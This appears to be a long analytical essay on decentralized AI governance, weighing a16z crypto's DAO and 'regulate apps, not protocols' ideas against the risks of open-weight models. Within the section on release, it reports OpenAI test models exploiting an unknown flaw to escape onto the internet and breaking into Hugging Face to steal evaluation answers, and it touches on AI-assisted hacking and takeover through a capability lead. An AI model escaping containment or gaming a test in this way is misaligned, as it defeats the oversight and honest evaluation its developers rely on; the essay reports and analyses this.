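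Suppose an AI network has issued 100 million tokens and asks the holders whether to spend its reserves on a new training run. Holders of 94.5 million tokens don't vote. Holders of 2.3 million vote yes and holders of 2.7 million vote no. A fund with the remaining 500,000 then votes yes, and the proposal passes by 2.8 million to 2.7 million. A fund with 0.5% of the tokens has decided how to spend reserves shared by all the holders. If the fund also owns the data centre that will do the training, it could profit even if the decision ruins the network.

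In the second essay, also from a16z crypto, Jennings designs a better system for an imaginary online marketplace called Blockzaar. He would limit votes to fees, spending and upgrades, and let competing apps settle the rest. Changes would need the approval of two councils. One would have twelve seats, four each for the biggest app operators, service providers and sellers. The other would have eight delegates chosen by token holders, who could replace them at any time. The business seats would change hands as companies grew or shrank, and members might have to lock up some of their own tokens while they served.

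In the example, the fund would then have to win over both councils, and 0.5% of the tokens wouldn't be enough. But Jennings gives the business seats to whoever handles the most trade, with extra votes for the top performers. In an AI network, those would probably include the owners of the largest data centres, so his system could give power to the companies the network was supposed to counterbalance. He also recognizes that one owner might control several of the businesses, and suggests checking taxpayer numbers or using proof of personhood, but neither would keep out a large company that qualified honestly.

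Jennings also says his remedies may not suit systems that change quickly or have a civic purpose. He wasn't writing about AI, but by his own conditions the remedies are a poor fit for it, because AI changes every month and the argument that it threatens freedom is a civic one.

He gives no figures for how concentrated DAO votes are. dshr collects several better measurements for blockchains themselves. In 2017, Srinivasan and Lee counted how many parties would have to combine to control 51% of each part of a network. For mining, the work that then secured both blockchains, they counted five for Bitcoin and three for Ethereum. Ethereum has since replaced mining with a system in which people put up tokens as a deposit, but in May 2023 the two largest operators held 46% of the deposits. In March 2024 one producer assembled 47% of the blocks.

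Ethereum could still pass Jennings's test despite these figures. The largest operator, Lido, is a pool, and no single share was big enough to dictate the rules. But Ethereum is much less spread out than you would expect from its thousands of machines.

dshr blames economies of scale. A network that anyone can join has to pay its participants, and those with the cheapest electricity and the most machines keep more of the money and expand. He expects this to happen to any successful network of this kind. Jennings's councils and term limits change who votes, but they do nothing about who can run computers most cheaply. AI training has especially strong economies of scale, so a successful network would probably end up depending on a few large operators. That would still be better than depending on one.

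### Does openness win in the end?

Christian Catalini, who worked on Facebook's abandoned digital currency Libra, also fears that a few companies or officials will decide who gets the best AI. But in *Intelligence wants to be free*, he criticizes people on his own side who think believing in openness is enough, a mistake he admits making with Libra. He thinks open networks eventually win, but never by copying the centralized product. Linux, for example, didn't succeed on desktop computers but did once cloud computing arrived. He expects open AI to succeed through specialist data, expertise and tools for checking a model's work.

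If he is right, crypto networks shouldn't compete to train ever larger general-purpose models over the internet. His alternative needs far less from them, and Linux spread without a token, but somebody must keep publishing good open-weight models. Catalini also takes some of his argument on faith, since one success doesn't show that open networks usually win. dshr describes decades of attempts at decentralized systems that nearly all failed, and notes that even email increasingly runs through a few big providers.

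a16z's optimism has a poor record too. Tomlin, reviewing the firm's old crypto predictions for Protos in October 2026, found that a partner had expected games such as Axie Infinity to bring in hundreds of millions of users or more, before that game collapsed. Ben Horowitz bet in 2014 that 10% of Americans would be using bitcoin every month by 2019, and lost. In 2021 another partner, Ali Yahya, compared the potential of DAOs to what the internet did for messaging. Tomlin calls this "quaint", given how often people ignore, exploit or bypass them.

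None of the predictions Tomlin quotes came from Jennings. Tomlin also looked specifically for failures, so his review can't show how often a16z was right, and one of his examples, Marc Andreessen's 2014 forecast about Bitcoin, has until 2034 to come true. Still, several of the predictions failed because far fewer people wanted to use crypto products than a16z expected. The firm's 2025 estimate was 40 to 70 million monthly users, while Chris Dixon talks about reaching a billion daily users. A decentralized AI network would also need many customers, because issuing tokens only postpones the need for someone to pay for the computers.

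## Does spreading AI widely make it safer or more dangerous?

Jennings doesn't seem to have published anything about AI safety. The best guide to what he might think is his 2022 proposal for crypto, to regulate the businesses that offer apps but not the protocols beneath them. His colleagues at a16z want a similar rule for AI that would punish harmful uses but not regulate the development of models. The comparison works for most everyday misuse, but not for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, because nobody can take such a model back once the public has it.

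### Apps, protocols and models

A protocol is a set of shared rules that lets different programs work together. Email depends on one called SMTP, and Gmail is an app that uses it. In a16z crypto's *Regulate Web3 Apps, Not Protocols*, Jennings argues that governments should treat crypto the way they treated the early internet. The US can make YouTube take down a terrorist recruitment video without regulating the protocol that streams it. He says a protocol can't make subjective judgments, such as which emails are spam or which tokens are securities, or follow the conflicting rules of 195 countries. He thinks it doesn't need to, because the businesses that run apps can obey the law wherever they operate.

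Jennings and Brian Quintenz, a former US commodities regulator, shorten this to "Regulate businesses, not software" in a16z crypto's *Regulate Web3 Apps, Not Protocols Part II*. They would be strictest with apps that make a profit or exist mainly to help people do something the law restricts. They don't expect to stop all crime, since even if Gmail blocked every phishing email, a criminal could send one directly through SMTP, the email protocol. Jennings accepts this as long as a technology's benefits are likely to far outweigh its harms, including those from illegal use.

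The a16z rule for AI comes from Jai Ramaswamy, Matt Perault and Martin Casado, who discuss it in the firm's podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, which does not feature Jennings. They want lawmakers to focus on harmful uses until they better understand AI's "marginal risk", the danger it adds to what people could already do with other tools. Existing criminal, civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply to people using AI. They argue that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and soon out of date. They also think uncertainty about such rules discourages open releases and favours large companies over startups.

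a16z sometimes exaggerates the restrictions it opposes. It has described SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, as a proposal to ban open source. The bill contained no such ban, although its critics had reason to fear that its safety requirements would make developers nervous about publishing their models.

Both rules put responsibility on someone close enough to the harm to recognize it. If a bank uses AI to reject loan applicants illegally, a regulator can act against the bank, and the model's developer may never have heard of the case.

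But SMTP only delivers a phishing email, while a model can write one, look for weaknesses in the victim's computer and try something else if the first attack fails, so the danger can come from the model itself. Jennings also exempts protocols because nobody can make them comply, but a company that is still training a model can test it, add safeguards or decide not to publish it. Taken at face value, "Regulate businesses, not software" would cover OpenAI and Moonshot, so Jennings's reasoning gives a16z less support than the similar slogans suggest.

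The biggest difference is how much misuse the public can tolerate. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a technology and the law stops 990 of them. If the technology is a token exchange, ten people make illegal trades and the law has worked well. If it is a model that can guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, and each of the ten has an independent 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Such a model would probably fail Jennings's own comparison of benefits and costs.

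### What happens after release

A company that keeps a model on its own computers can switch it off. OpenAI did this in July 2026, after models it was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated and encrypted one of them, an unreleased research prototype, and restricted its own researchers' access to it. If OpenAI had already published the prototype's parameters, thousands of people might have had copies, and no company or court could have collected them all.

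Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Commercial models rely partly on separate programs, called classifiers, to block dangerous requests. OpenAI had left these off during its test and made the models less likely to refuse, to measure their full hacking ability. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without classifiers and retrain it to refuse less.

Criminals are already using open models. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use programs that can make many hacking attempts in a row with little supervision. They combine these programs with "cheap, capable open models" or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. One of the programs, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on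 the European Commission in October. Such programs originally had lawful uses in security testing, so a regulator who looked mainly at an app's purpose, as Jennings and Quintenz suggest, might have treated them leniently.

The NCSC's findings partly support a16z's argument about marginal risk. The agency said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would otherwise lack, and good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. However, attacks can become more common without becoming more sophisticated. If an afternoon of cheap computing can replace a week of skilled work, criminals can attack many more victims. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term.

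The findings don't show how much of this harm depends on open models, because they group open models with resold access to commercial ones. If open models disappeared, some criminals would switch to the resellers.

Other harm doesn't require an advanced model. According to Johnston, a16z has invested in a platform that hosts thousands of deepfake models, 96% of them targeting identifiable women, and people have used these models to make content that sexualizes children. Jennings's rule would work reasonably well here, because the platform is a business that can delete the models. a16z's rule would work too if the law counted hosting a model as a use of it. Neither rule would remove copies people had already saved.

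The Record reported in November 2026 that the Republican chairs of two US House committees had called American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk. The chairs warned that once companies depended on the models, removing them would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also wanted the US to build up its own open models, so their objection is mainly to China, though an American open-weight model would be just as difficult to recall.

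### Who answers for a network nobody controls?

After the break-in, OpenAI had staff who could work with Hugging Face, report the software flaw that its models had exploited, and bring in outside investigators. A network that no one controls might not have anyone with the authority or money to do these things.

Jennings recognizes part of this problem in a16z crypto's *Regulate Web3 Apps, Not Protocols Part III*. Nobody earns a fee when a spam email passes through SMTP, but a crypto exchange can pay the members of its DAO a commission on every trade, including illegal ones. This gives the members a reason to encourage illegal trading, perhaps by paying someone to build an app that allows it. Jennings calls this the "Web3 DAO Dilemma" and admits that regulating apps alone doesn't solve it.

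He would bar the DAO from taking fees from apps that break the rules, and from running, funding or advertising them. Each app would connect to the network through its own gateway, a small program on the blockchain, so that each trade could be traced to the app that sent it. He rejects a blacklist because a banned developer could open another gateway. A list of approved apps would be harder to get around, but developers would need the DAO's permission, and the network would no longer be open to everyone.

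An AI network might run an open-weight model and pay its DAO a fee for each answer. If an app used the network to sell hacking help, Jennings's remedy would stop the DAO from profiting. But the app could still get its answers, and a hacker who had downloaded the model could avoid the network entirely. Removing the profit should reduce the amount of illegal activity, which is the main concern with illegal trades, but it does little to stop a single catastrophic request.

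Jennings and Quintenz argue that pursuing people who run a protocol or an app but had no part in a crime violates due process, and Jennings wants governments to go after the criminals themselves. This is fair to a programmer who wrote useful software ten years ago, but it does less for a hospital whose attacker is anonymous, abroad or broke. A network could set aside some of its fees for victims, but somebody would still have to judge their claims, and compensation would not help against a pandemic.

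### Defenders need good models too

The Hugging Face break-in is also the best example of an open model making people safer. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to analyse the attacker's actions after commercial models blocked the work. The attacker had used a malicious dataset to run commands on one of the company's machines, then stolen credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events.

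The log was full of real attack commands, and the commercial models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies those models as Claude Opus and Fable. The company used GLM-5.2 to do in hours what it says would usually take days. It now advises other organizations to choose and test a similar model before they need one.

Hugging Face added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was less cautious. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes his statement that the incident proved no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. One incident can't prove that much, and Delangue has a commercial interest in open models because his company hosts them.

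Closed labs can also help defenders. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives trusted security teams access to its models. If that had happened a month earlier, Hugging Face might not have needed GLM-5.2. But defenders have to wait while a lab decides whether to trust them, and an attacker with an open-weight model doesn't. A small charity is likely to wait longer for approval than a well-known AI company.

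Keeping the models closed didn't prevent this attack. OpenAI's own models used an unknown software flaw to get online during their test, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. Hugging Face had at first suspected either a commercial model tricked into misbehaving or an open-weight model without restrictions. If only one or two companies hold the most dangerous models, mistakes can happen in fewer places, but a single mistake can still affect everyone else.

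Open-weight models are also easier for outsiders to inspect. Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, have been assessing how OpenAI's models behaved during the incident, but they needed OpenAI's cooperation. Any researcher with enough computers can test GLM-5.2 without permission. Still, nobody can read a model's billions of parameters like ordinary software, so tests can find dangerous behaviour but can't rule it out. And if researchers find a serious flaw, the copies already in circulation will still have it.

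A single controller could also abuse its power or leave people without a choice. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) describes a vision in which a powerful AI that loves humanity acts as a benevolent dictator. According to the essay, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested with great uncertainty that AI systems might one day decide how to distribute resources to people. Even if such a system worked as its designers intended, anyone who disliked its decisions would have no alternative. Jennings's argument from liberty seems at least as relevant to this possibility as to social networks.

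### Would anyone stop a model that could cause mass harm?

Suppose a company has trained the model from the earlier example, which can guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, and plans to publish it. a16z's rule, read literally, would let the company publish it and leave the police to deal with anyone who misused it. Ramaswamy and his colleagues might make an exception, since they oppose rules on development only until the marginal risks are clearer, and this risk would be very clear. But someone would have to discover the risk before release, and a law that doesn't regulate development wouldn't require anyone to check for it.

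Vitalik Buterin, who founded Ethereum, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the computing startup Extropic, disagree about how fast AI should develop. They debated this in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), whose title uses Verdon's online name. Verdon defends effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", the view that people should push for progress as fast as possible. Buterin prefers "d/acc", where the d stands for defensive or decentralized. He also wants progress, but with more care to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. According to Coinlive, he said in the debate that reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) in eight years would be safer than reaching it in four.

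Verdon's philosophy gives no obvious reason to hold the virus model back, though he might well make an exception for it. Buterin's philosophy does, because a delay would give people time to prepare vaccines and other defences, though the delay is only worthwhile if somebody uses it that way.

Buterin has also explained why secrecy can be dangerous. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that if every AI grows exponentially, the leader's relative advantage stays the same, but if growth is faster than that, the advantage increases. Suppose one lab's AI has a capability of 4 and another's has 2. If both double each year, the first stays twice as capable. If each instead squares its capability every year, they reach 16 and 4 after one year and 256 and 16 after two, so the first is then 16 times as capable. In the worst case, whoever makes the first big leap could take over.

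A company that withholds its best model from the public still has it, so withholding the virus model would reduce one danger but might increase another. Publishing it wouldn't necessarily remove the second danger, because rivals also need enough computing power to keep up, and today's crypto networks have far too little.

Alex Chalmers proposes a compromise in Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*. He would leave the large labs in place and surround them with institutions that can refuse their products. A medical licensing body could reject an unsafe tool, an insurer could charge more to doctors who used it, and a public buyer could insist on certain standards. He draws on political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources. In eastern Spain, for example, local associations of farmers share out the water from each canal, and a tribunal in Valencia settles disputes. Chalmers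 is arguing mainly with activists who want communities to own and run small AI models. He doubts that they can say who belongs to a community or stop an organized minority from taking it over.

Chalmers leaves a few problems to governments, including securing the most advanced models' parameters and setting thresholds for dangerous abilities, so he would probably want a government to stop the company from publishing the virus model. His position is the most convincing because it could prevent the worst releases while leaving models like GLM-5.2 available to defenders, as long as those models stayed below the threshold.

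However, it depends heavily on the governments. A medical board has no power over a criminal with a downloaded model, and a government that can block a release for safety reasons could also block one it finds politically inconvenient. Chalmers accepts that governments may need to coordinate, and they almost certainly would, because a model published in one country is soon available in all of them, and some of the best open-weight models come from China.
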